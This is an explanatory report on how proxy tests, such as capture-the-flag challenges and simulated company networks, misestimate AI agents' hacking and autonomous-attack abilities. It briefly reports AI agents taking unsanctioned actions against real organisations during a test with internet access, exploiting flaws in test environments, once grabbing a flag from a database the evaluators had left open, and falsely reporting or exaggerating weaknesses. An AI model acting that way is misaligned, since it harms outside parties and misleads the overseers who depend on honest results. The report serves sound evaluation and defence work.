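# How simplified test tasks can overstate AI systems' ability to hack and to act autonomously

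## What test tasks simplify and why it matters

AI developers and government institutes test AI systems to estimate whether they could break into computer networks, copy themselves to other machines or carry out long projects without supervision. Testing these activities directly is often too dangerous, costly or slow, so testers mostly use a stand-in, called a proxy task. It might be a hacking puzzle, a simulated company network or one piece of a larger job. A proxy task is always simpler or more favourable than the real situation in some ways, which are called idealizations. Because of them, a system that does well in the test may do much worse against a real target or, less obviously, better.

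### Why evaluators use proxies, and what rests on the scores

Most of these tests concern agents, which are AI models that have tools, such as a command line, and run in a loop so that they can act over many steps. Testing agents near real targets can cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, left internet access open during a hacking test in July 2026. Agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

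Safer tests that stay close to reality are possible but expensive. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) judge that tests with live defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and their outcome depends on the defenders' skill. Real attack campaigns can also run for months, and Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues point out in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* that it is hard to repeat such long campaigns under the same conditions. AISI also often has only a short time with a model before its release, which Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, gives as one reason for the institute's early bet on tests that a computer can grade.

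Developers and governments set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which extra precautions apply, and use test scores to judge whether a model has reached one. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the measures it took in response, including stricter security controls and a pause on internal work with the model that did not yet meet them. By September OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. (Hardened systems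 are configured to remove or limit weaknesses.) OpenAI had to use test results and expert opinion to infer whether Astra could do this to real systems.

The law relies on the same kind of reasoning. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) gives voluntary guidance on how to do so. In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

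### From a puzzle to a company network

Take an invented haulage firm, Marlow Freight, whose payroll database an attacker wants to copy.

The cheapest proxy to run is a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a hacking puzzle in which the player exploits a planted weakness to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Evaluators put a copy of Marlow's staff login page on a single server, give it a known weakness and hide a flag behind it. They tell the agent which server to attack and what to bring back, and a program checks the answer. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for Cybench, a set of 39 such puzzles from four hacking competitions. The agent works in a sealed environment, may submit up to three answers per puzzle, and gets a score averaged over three separate runs.

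A cyber range is a more complex test, in which the agent must carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network of several machines. Marlow's range might have a dozen laptops and servers. The agent begins with a foothold, meaning access inside the network, which here is an ordinary employee's account on one laptop. The designers have deliberately left a chain of weaknesses from that laptop to the payroll server, each making the next one reachable. AISI built its earlier ranges this way, with attack chains that start from initial network access.

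The real Marlow has 600 machines, an outside company that handles its logins, two forgotten servers and a contractor who watches for alerts at night. Nobody, including Marlow's own staff, knows whether there is a way to reach the payroll database.

Models behave partly at random, so evaluators run each task several times, and they have a choice of how to report the results. The plainest figure is the share of runs that succeed. Another is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, put into its current form for models that write programs. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

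$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An agent that solves the Marlow puzzle 20% of the time has a pass@5 of 67%, and a reader who sees only the larger number could easily overestimate how reliably the agent succeeds.

In practice evaluators do not know p. From n runs with c successes, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that k runs picked from the n would all be failures. With 2 successes in 10 runs, that gives a pass@5 of 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% straight into the simpler formula gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut comes out too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimate depends on every run being an independent draw. That is easy to arrange in a laboratory, where evaluators can reset the machines. Marlow does not reset itself after a failed break-in.

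### How idealizations push a score up

Nine simplifications recur in these tests: the goal is stated, the task is guaranteed to be solvable, a route to the solution has been planted, the system starts with a foothold, no one is actively defending the target, noisy actions carry no penalty, the system can retry without penalty, the scale is small, and scoring is automatic.

A stated goal, guaranteed solvability and a planted route all save the agent from searching in the wrong place. An agent that knows the login page hides a flag can treat each failure as a reason to try something else on the same page. An attacker targeting a real firm has to work out what is worth taking, and could spend a week on a server that has no vulnerabilities. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, say CTFs have a "presumption of guilt" because the agent can count on every target being vulnerable. They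 built test networks that mix vulnerable machines with fully patched ones, without disclosing how many there are of each. The models they tried, which are now well out of date, did markedly worse in complex networks than on single machines, although those networks were also harder in other ways. CTFs often go further and include explicit hints, which Missotten and colleagues note are rare in working systems. A network can be breakable by accident, without a planted route, but when the route is planted, its weaknesses are designed to fit together, so each one the agent finds is probably part of the solution.

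When a test gives the agent a foothold in the network, the agent doesn't have to break in. Ghanem explained that AISI's ranges assumed initial access because attackers have many ways to get it, and the institute wanted to know what a model could do next. This is reasonable for studying the later stages of an attack, but the score can overstate an agent's chance of completing the whole attack. Suppose an agent would get into Marlow's network 30% of the time and, once inside, reach payroll 50% of the time. It would score 50% on the range but complete the whole theft only 15% of the time.

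Some tests leave out active defenders, the people or automated systems that watch for an attack and respond while it is under way. This is different from leaving out hardening, since a well-configured network with nobody watching is hardened but has no active defender. A test can also record a lot of "noise", activity that would set off alerts, such as rapidly probing every machine in a building, without lowering the agent's score. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the absence of defenders and alert penalties made its ranges easier targets than real networks. Ghanem put the ability to avoid detection by monitoring at the top of the list of things to check.

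The lack of a defender matters even more when an agent can retry without consequence. The agent in the earlier example has a 20% chance of success per attempt and a pass@5 of 67%. If each failed attempt has an even chance of alerting the contractor, who then shuts the attacker out for good, the same agent's chance of success within five attempts drops to 33%. Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if any one of five attempts succeeded. This is a fair way to find out whether a model can ever do a task, but it poorly predicts success in a break-in where one failed attempt may end the attack.

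Small test tasks leave out much of the tedious work of hacking. Ghanem described a typical CTF as having at most a handful of machines, all visible to one another, with few false leads and little need for reconnaissance. Missotten and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time moving between machines after the initial break-in. The estimate is rough, since it comes from a security company's 2016 white paper, but a single-server puzzle involves no movement between machines at all.

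Automatic scoring makes it possible to run hundreds of tests. As Liu and colleagues note, it also prevents an agent from passing by falsely claiming success, because the agent must produce the flag. But an agent can still pass for the wrong reason. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites research in which agents exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the puzzle as designed. A matching string also shows only that the agent found some text. The match does not show whether the agent can take the further step of copying Marlow's payroll records out of the building.

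Long office and software test tasks are simplified in similar ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, scores tasks on some of the missing features, which it calls "messiness".

### The realism gap, and why more runs do not close it

All these effects combine into one quantity, the realism gap:

$$\text{realism gap} = P(\text{success in test}) - P(\text{success in real conditions})$$

Both probabilities refer to the same model with the same tools, goal and budget. If an agent reaches the payroll server in 60% of runs on the Marlow range, and would reach it in 10% of runs at the real Marlow, the gap is 50 percentage points. Evaluators can measure the first rate but usually not the second, which is why they built the range.

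*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reports a 100% average on isolated network-attack tasks and no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This contrast is good evidence that the isolated tasks leave out something important. But the two results come from different tasks, so they don't meet the formula's conditions and don't show a realism gap of 100 points.

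Sampling error is a different problem. An agent whose true success rate on the Marlow range is 60% could easily score 40% or 80% in ten runs by chance. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 15 percentage points for ten runs and 1.5 points for a thousand. A thousand runs therefore measure the agent's success rate on the range precisely, but the gap between that rate and the rate at the real firm is still 50 points. This gap is a bias, an error in the same direction on every run, so averaging does not remove it.

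The EU Code calls the two internal and external validity. Internal validity is accuracy within the test setting, and the Code's examples of how to show it include large enough samples and measures of statistical significance. External validity is whether the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests showing this by documenting how the environment diverges from the real context and how diverse the test environments are. Testing on varied ranges helps because repeated runs on one range only give evidence about that range. But if all the ranges lack defenders, their results will share any bias this causes.

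### When a test scores too low

Simplification can also put the attacker at a disadvantage. A test usually fixes one target, while a criminal who wants any firm's payroll data can move on to the next firm. If an agent has a 1% chance of success against a company like Marlow, it has a 95% chance of at least one success against 300 such companies, assuming the attempts are independent. A range that measures the 1% correctly would therefore badly understate the threat to hauliers as a group.

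Tests also rule out some methods. AISI's ranges, as Ghanem described them in 2025, did not cover tricking a company's staff, which real attackers routinely do. Safety rules can narrow the options further. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had allowed internet access to mirror an attacker's tools, then tightened that access after the July incident. It had good reason to, but an attacker can use the internet freely and the tested agent cannot. String matching can also deny an agent credit if it takes over the payroll server by an unexpected path and never opens the file containing the flag.

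Under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that fails to bring out its full ability, has the same effect. It can result from poor tools, weak instructions or too small a budget. AISI capped each attempt on its ranges at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. AISI also used a cap when estimating time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long skilled people take) that a model completes at a stated success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without this cap, success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate time horizon reliably. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU Code as requiring signatories to minimise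 under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could do with the model.

Strictly, under-elicitation lies outside the realism gap, because the formula holds tools and budget constant. The person reading the score gets everything mixed together:

$$\text{reported score} - \text{real threat} = \text{sampling error} + \text{realism gap} - \text{elicitation shortfall}$$

Here the "real threat" is the success rate that a well-equipped attacker would get from the model, and the "elicitation shortfall" is how far the evaluators' set-up falls below that rate under real conditions. Suppose the Marlow evaluators report a success rate of 70%, of which 10 points are luck, so the true rate on the range is 60%. The same set-up would succeed 10% of the time at the real firm, a gap of 50 points. An attacker with better tools and more money would succeed there 25% of the time, so the elicitation shortfall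 is 15 points. The reported rate is therefore 45 points above the real threat (10 + 50 − 15). If the gap were small enough and the shortfall large enough, the reported rate would be too low.

Some evidence indicates that reports have understated AI systems' hacking ability. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) observes that leading models scored around 50% or below on several hacking benchmarks while criminals were already using AI frequently and successfully. This is suggestive at best, because the criminals could choose their victims and steer the model themselves, so their goals and budgets differed from those in the benchmarks.

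Some features of a test can overstate an AI system's ability while others understate it. In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range, in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists conditions that make the result look too good: no human or AI responders, a small network, a narrow goal, and a configuration mistake that gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Zorz also relays AISI's view that better tooling, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could each have improved performance. Counting the factors on each side doesn't show whether the result overstates or understates the models' ability, because a single alert defender might matter more than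 all the other factors combined, or might hardly slow the agent down. Evaluators have to run tests to find out the direction and size of the error.

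## Capture-the-flag challenges

AISI began tracking AI systems' hacking ability in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) and later to simulated networks. In about two years, the best models went from barely managing its beginner CTFs to solving most of its expert ones. But an agent attempting a CTF knows that a weakness exists and roughly where to look, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of how the agent would do against a firm like Marlow Freight.

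### How a CTF benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The full version of Cybench, which many AI companies use, has 40 professional-level puzzles. Its makers chose puzzles that were recent in 2024 and ranged widely in difficulty, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The usual score is pass@1, the average share of single attempts that succeed.

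Evaluators often leave out some of the 40 puzzles, which makes scores a little hard to compare. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) used 38 in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. Anthropic ran 35 on Claude Mythos Preview because of infrastructure limits, and the model solved all of them on every attempt, according to *Section 3*, Anthropic's summary of the cyber results, published with the model. If the model had failed all five missing puzzles, it would have scored 87.5%.

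AISI sorts its own CTFs into four tiers of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It runs recent models five times on each task and reports the average success rate for each tier. Each attempt has a limit of 2.5 million tokens on the two easier tiers and 50 million on the two harder ones, which affects how the scores compare across tiers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Mythos Preview scored roughly 95% on the non-expert tier and 85% on the apprentice tier. AISI reported a score of 73% on the expert tier, where the model could use 20 times as many tokens.

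OpenAI uses a different rule. It runs a model 16 times on each puzzle and reports pass@12, according to Epoch AI. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's CTF success rate rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. If the 76% is a pass@12 score, the success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 11%, if every puzzle were equally hard for the model, to 76%, if the model always solved some puzzles and never solved the others. The rise is real either way, but it doesn't show how often a single break-in attempt would succeed.

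### From beginner puzzles to saturation

In early 2024 the best models could barely complete AISI's beginner tasks. A year later their results depended heavily on how hard the puzzles were. Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven hacking competitions in 2025, most of them designed for people. The puzzles were new, so Claude could not have seen the answers in training. At PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students whose puzzles range from beginner to expert level, Claude solved 32 of 41 and finished in the top 3% of teams. At PlaidCTF, a much harder contest held in April, it solved nothing, as did about 70% of the teams that entered. It also solved nothing a week later at the qualifier for DEF CON's CTF, one of the most difficult contests.

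Claude reached the same limit within a single contest, which Airbnb ran for technology companies in June 2025. It solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. Once the easier puzzles ran out, it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level task in AISI's suite, but in April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at such tasks. By May the latest models had reached nearly 100% on the longest of AISI's self-contained hacking tasks. In later tests by Irregular, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also averaged 100% on isolated network-attack tasks.

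A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. This can happen below 100%, because faulty instructions or other defects make some tasks impossible to solve. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some recent models had mostly saturated the company's existing task sets, including tasks it rated as hard.

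In spring 2026, several commentators argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic had therefore exaggerated. Epoch AI found that some of the comparisons behind this claim used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used saturated benchmarks, where scores were so close to the maximum that a large difference in ability could hardly show up. On newer and harder tests, the April version of Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5.

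Small token budgets can also make models look less capable than they are. Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens rarely helped, because it soon lost track of its work or failed to recover from a mistake. AISI and Irregular then found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, and solved some tasks that no model had solved before. A low score on a small token budget is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it was a few years ago.

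### What an agent adds for a novice

High benchmark scores don't show whether an ordinary person could use the skill. RAND has unusually direct evidence on this because it gave the same challenges first to people with chatbots and later to an agent.

In the first study, novices and more technical users, some with a background in security, had up to eight hours to work on a set of CTFs. Some participants had help from the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the human supervisors did little more than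 deal with hung processes.

The later study used newer models and let the AI act directly, whereas in the earlier one it advised a person who had to type the commands. RAND's comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes, but Anthropic's experience at PicoCTF suggests that letting the AI act directly makes a large difference. Claude progressed most slowly there while a researcher was describing the puzzles to it in a chat window, and did far better once it had direct access to a standard set of security tools. A study of people using chatbots can therefore badly underestimate what the same people could do with an agent.

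A person who can install a program can now solve these puzzles without knowing how to hack. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon. That is plausible, but the test machines were known to be vulnerable. A novice who wanted Marlow's payroll data would first have to find out whether any of its 600 machines was vulnerable.

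The comparison also can't show how a novice with an agent would do against a defended target, because nobody was watching the machines and nothing happened when an attempt failed. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may be helping defenders too, and a test of attack alone leaves that out. A novice using an agent that costs a few dollars to run might break into an unmonitored server but get caught attacking a monitored one.

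One AI model saved time and money by building on the progress another model had already made on a target. This is a flaw in the test's design, since the second model's result partly reflects the first model's work. It is also a realistic danger, because a company that only half repairs a system after a break-in may leave the next attacker a shortcut.

### One named site or a whole domain

CTF designers can make their puzzles more realistic by copying weaknesses from real breaches. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, used ten practice websites with weaknesses based on real hacks of companies including an airline, a bank and the AI developer DeepSeek. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. An experienced human tester had already solved all ten challenges to make sure they were fair.

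The three models solved the same nine. Including failed attempts, six cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10. Companies pay rewards, called bounties, to people who report flaws, and the listed bounties for eight of the ten weaknesses were between $2,000 and $27,500. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a bounty hunter has to find the one weak page among everything a company has online, whereas these agents received the address of a website that was certain to have a flaw.

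Wiz Research and Irregular also tested the agents without that help, by pointing them at the whole domain that hosted the challenges and asking them to find weaknesses anywhere on it. The agents did noticeably worse. They often found several flags in one run but did not solve all nine challenges they had solved one at a time, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site, tried superficial things on each and seldom dug into a promising lead, while the human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared.

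This is one of the few experiments that removes a single idealization, the named target, while keeping the same weaknesses, tools and flags. The result shows that naming a target inflates scores, though the effect on cost is modest, since a success without one still cost between $1 and $10. That effect is also a lower limit on what searching would cost in practice, because the domain had so many vulnerable sites that an agent was likely to come across one by chance. At Marlow, an agent could spend days searching machines that have no vulnerabilities.

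The flags themselves helped the agents by giving them a clear sign of success. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that without such a sign, agents reported weaknesses that didn't exist, exaggerated minor findings and had trouble telling useful access from noise. The broad test kept the flags, so it doesn't measure this effect.

On three of the nine solved challenges, the agents found the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs. Wiz Research and Irregular count these as solved because a run cost about $2 and four or five runs would probably be enough. At a 30% success rate, at least one of five independent runs would succeed 83% of the time. The two companies also judge that so few repeats are unlikely to set off an alarm. That may be right for a public website that gets constant automated probing, but they didn't test it.

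In the challenge that all the models failed, the agents kept attacking the website, but the way in was a set of login details that someone had left in public code. In another case, an agent that had run out of approaches explored the test system, found a database that the evaluators had left open by mistake, and took the flag from there. The evaluators then closed off access to the database. A real attacker would have been free to do the same as the agent, but a flag taken this way did not show that the agent could exploit the website.

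Finally, Wiz Research and Irregular asked an agent to work out how an intruder had broken into the systems of a real customer of Wiz, a cloud security company. The agent received three starting points from an earlier scan, made about 500 tool calls over an hour, and found nothing. A human investigator searched more widely and found the way in within about five minutes. One case is not enough to estimate a success rate, and the starting points were misleading. But the agent never looked beyond them, which is the same weakness that the broad test exposed, and unlike in a CTF challenge, no author had checked beforehand that it was looking in the right place.

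### A "reality check" on web hacking

In May 2026, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues published *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, which they call a reality check on claims that AI agents hack nearly as well as people. They tested agents on 30 web challenges from a collection by XBOW, a company that builds AI hacking tools. The challenges covered 14 kinds of weakness and had no published solutions. The agents received only a web address.

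The researchers built three agents. In the simplest, one AI model did everything. The second added another model that judged each step before the agent took it, and the third added a planner that first explored the site and proposed how to attack it. With GPT-5, each design solved 19 of the 30 challenges at least once in three runs. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19. With the older GPT-4.1, the simplest design solved only nine, so changing the model affected the best-case score far more than adding a judge or planner.

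The extra parts did make the agents more reliable. The simplest design succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs and the most complex in 53, and the number of challenges solved in all three runs rose from 12 to 16. Counting a challenge as solved after one success in three runs hides this improvement, which would matter to an attacker who gets only one try. This scoring also makes the tie with Claude Code misleading. Both systems solved 19 of the 30 challenges, but Claude Code had one run at each and the best GPT-5 design had three. The single-attempt success rate was 63% for Claude Code and 59% for the GPT-5 design, a difference too small to mean much with 30 challenges.

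The planner correctly identified the weakness in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the agent then succeeded in 19 of those 23. Recognising what was wrong with a site was therefore a bigger obstacle than exploiting it. Agents did worst at noticing flaws in a site's business rules, such as a checkout process that a customer can complete in the wrong order, because they kept looking for standard technical faults. This makes CTF scores a poor guide to real-world ability, because the challenges already reveal so much about where the weakness is.

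The evidence doesn't support Bouchari and colleagues' conclusion that the shared ceiling of 19 suggests fundamental limits in how AI models reason about security. Three of the four challenges that the agent recognised but failed to exploit needed a web browser, which the agents didn't have. Another challenge required doing several things at once, and the researchers' own agents could only take one step at a time. These are cases of under-elicitation. The models tested were also some way behind the best available in May 2026.

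The comparison with people is also weak. The researchers had solved all 30 challenges themselves, so the human score was bound to be 100%. A fair comparison would give the same challenges, with a time limit, to people who had not seen them before. The study still gives good reason to distrust a headline success rate reported without the number of attempts, the tools and the list of failures.

### When the other side is also playing

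In nearly all of these puzzles, nobody is defending the target. In an attack-and-defence CTF, two teams each receive an identical vulnerable machine, and each tries to break into the other's while protecting its own. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches between AI teams on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking practice and contests. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, all using Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The defending agent had full administrative access to its own machine, while the attacking agent knew only the address of the other team's.

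Teams earned points for capturing flags and for keeping their services running. The second rule makes the contest more like real work, since a company cannot protect its payroll system by switching it off. With two teams in each of the 23 matches, there were 46 results:

| Outcome | Teams (of 46) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one weakness | 25 | 54.3% |
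| Defender fixed a weakness and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and the attacker never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

On the loosest measure, defence succeeded more often than attack (54.3% against 28.3%), a statistically significant difference that disappears when defenders also have to keep their services running. More than half of the teams that fixed a weakness lost some availability, often because the agent had changed settings unrelated to the weakness, such as those for remote login. Twelve matches were draws. Of the 11 wins, only three came from capturing flags, and the other eight went to the team whose services had stayed up better.

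Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers, but 46 results are too few to support that conclusion. The uncertainty range for the difference between the attackers' 28.3% and the defenders' 23.9% runs from about 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers', so the data are consistent with a large advantage for either side. The two kinds of success also aren't equivalent, because fixing one weakness doesn't protect a machine that has three. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the figures don't measure fully autonomous play.

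The experiment did not test the same attackers on the same machines without a defender, which would have been the most useful comparison for judging the realism gap. It therefore doesn't show how much higher the 28.3% would have been without defenders. The 15-minute limit may have stopped more attacks than the defenders did. The scoring also rewarded hardening machines quickly more directly than detecting and removing an intruder, which is what Marlow's night-time contractor would have to do.

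Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the matches, report that leading models scored around 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20% to 40% in attack-and-defence contests. Answering questions about hacking is easier than hacking against an opponent. But because the two scores come from different tasks, the difference between them does not measure how much an active defender hinders an attacker.

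### A steep trend on narrow tasks

Evaluators need a way to track progress when each new model scores close to the maximum. AISI uses a cyber time horizon, which its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. AISI assigns each task in a suite of self-contained hacking problems a completion time for a human expert. It timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. From a model's successes and failures, it then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes.

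In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. At the newer rate the horizon grows by a factor of 5.9 in a year, compared with 2.8 at the older one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

The estimated doubling time is fairly robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model from before Mythos Preview is left out, and AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's separate measurements on software tasks. The time horizons of the most capable models are much less certain, because the suite has few long tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.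 Without harder tasks, the suite can show that these models have long time horizons but can't measure how long they are.

A steep trend is a statement about speed, and what someone defending Marlow needs to know is a level. Suppose, for illustration, that the idealizations in the suite cut the length of task a model can handle in real conditions to a fixed fraction c of its measured horizon h. If h doubles every 4.7 months, then

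$$c \cdot h(t) = h\left(t - 4.7 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{c}\right)$$

where t is time in months. The real-world horizon then grows exactly as fast as the measured one but runs behind it. If c is one half, the delay is 4.7 months. If c is one tenth, it is almost 16 months. The test data look identical in both cases, so no amount of precision about the doubling time can tell an evaluator which is true.

The value of c could also change as models improve, because real break-ins differ from these tasks in kind as well as in length. An agent might become able to solve ten-hour puzzles and still trip an alarm in its first ten minutes on a monitored network, in which case c would shrink as the measured horizon grew. If better models also became better at avoiding detection, c would rise. AISI says its evidence does not show how these capabilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

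The trend still matters for planning. If c is roughly constant, even a tenfold shortfall gives defenders only about 16 months, which is not long for a company that takes years to replace old servers. Anyone who dismisses a CTF result as unrealistic should be able to name a real-world obstacle that will also stop the next model.

### What CTFs were good for

CTFs have been criticized before, and Ghanem gave their lack of realism as one reason AISI moved to cyber ranges. The case for CTFs is that they isolate skills that real attackers use. For example, an intruder may need to exploit a known type of flaw in a login page before carrying out the rest of a plan. The match can be close, as in the practice sites that Wiz Research and Irregular built, each of which reproduced a type of weakness that had exposed a real company.

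Isolating a skill also makes a failure easier to interpret. When an agent fails a puzzle about one type of flaw, the record of the run usually shows why, whereas after a failed long simulated attack, the evaluator has to work out which of many steps was the problem. Bouchari and colleagues could trace some failures to a missing browser and others to a misunderstanding of the site, because each puzzle was small and they knew the solution.

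While models still failed capture-the-flag challenges, their failures were useful evidence of their limits. Because Claude scored zero at PlaidCTF, Anthropic expected it to do poorly at the DEF CON qualifier, and it did. A model that cannot solve a puzzle with a guaranteed solution and no defenders watching is unlikely to do better against a defended company, provided that the evaluators gave it suitable tools and enough budget. In 2024 and early 2025, these failures were reasonable evidence that AI systems could not yet carry out difficult attacks alone.

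Success in these challenges never supported the conclusion that a model could hack real systems, and models now usually succeed. AISI said in April 2026 that tests without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. Developers' reports are changing as well. The results Anthropic highlighted in its summary of the later Claude Mythos 5.1's hacking ability included ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which use flaws in real software.

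CTF results may also have given early warning that models would succeed at harder tasks. AISI saw no model complete an expert-level CTF before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network from start to finish, and by December 2026 two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardened Zero Energy range.

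## Simulated company networks, from undefended to hardened

In a cyber range, unlike a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent has to keep an attack going across a whole network. In April 2026, the best model finished AISI's simulation of a weakly defended company in three runs out of ten. By December, two models were solving a hardened network in every run they completed. Nobody responded to the attacks in either test. A separate experiment compared each network with and without live defenders. The defenders sometimes stopped the attack completely, but partly by cutting off the company's own servers.

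### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

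Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network. In long simulated attacks, an agent that fails at an early stage leaves no evidence about its ability at later ones.

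AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, or later version, of Mythos Preview. AISI reported that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from the earlier checkpoint's three completions of The Last Ones to six is weak evidence by itself, since two sets of ten runs by the same model would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower makes the improvement more convincing.

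AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had gained access to the network. Almost every qualification in that conclusion matches a simplification in the test. The simulated company was small, had no active defenders or defensive tools, and was deliberately made vulnerable, and the model started with access to its network. AISI added that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The words "at least" leave room for the model to be more capable than the test showed, because it was still making progress when it reached its token limit.

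At Marlow Freight, then, Mythos Preview might reach the payroll server if an attacker had already got in, a workable chain of weaknesses existed and the night-time contractor was not watching. Even this narrow conclusion covers many possible victims, because many real companies are small and badly defended. AISI therefore gave organisations basic advice: install security updates, control who has access to what, and keep good logs.

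### What chained steps do to a score

A long attack can fail often even when each step is very likely to succeed. Suppose that every step of The Last Ones has the same chance of success p, that the steps are independent, and that a run ends at the first failure. To finish 30% of runs, a model then needs

$$p^{32} = 0.3, \qquad p = 0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963$$

or about 96.3% per step. Finishing 60% of runs, as the newer checkpoint did, takes 98.4% per step. A small improvement at each step therefore doubles the share of completed attacks, which is one reason why range results can jump between versions of a model. The same arithmetic makes longer attacks much harder. Over 64 steps, the two success rates would fall to 9% and 36%.

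The simple model also predicts how far an average run should get. A run completes at least k steps with probability p to the power k, and adding up these probabilities gives the average number of completed steps:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p\,(1 - p^{32})}{1 - p} \approx 18$$

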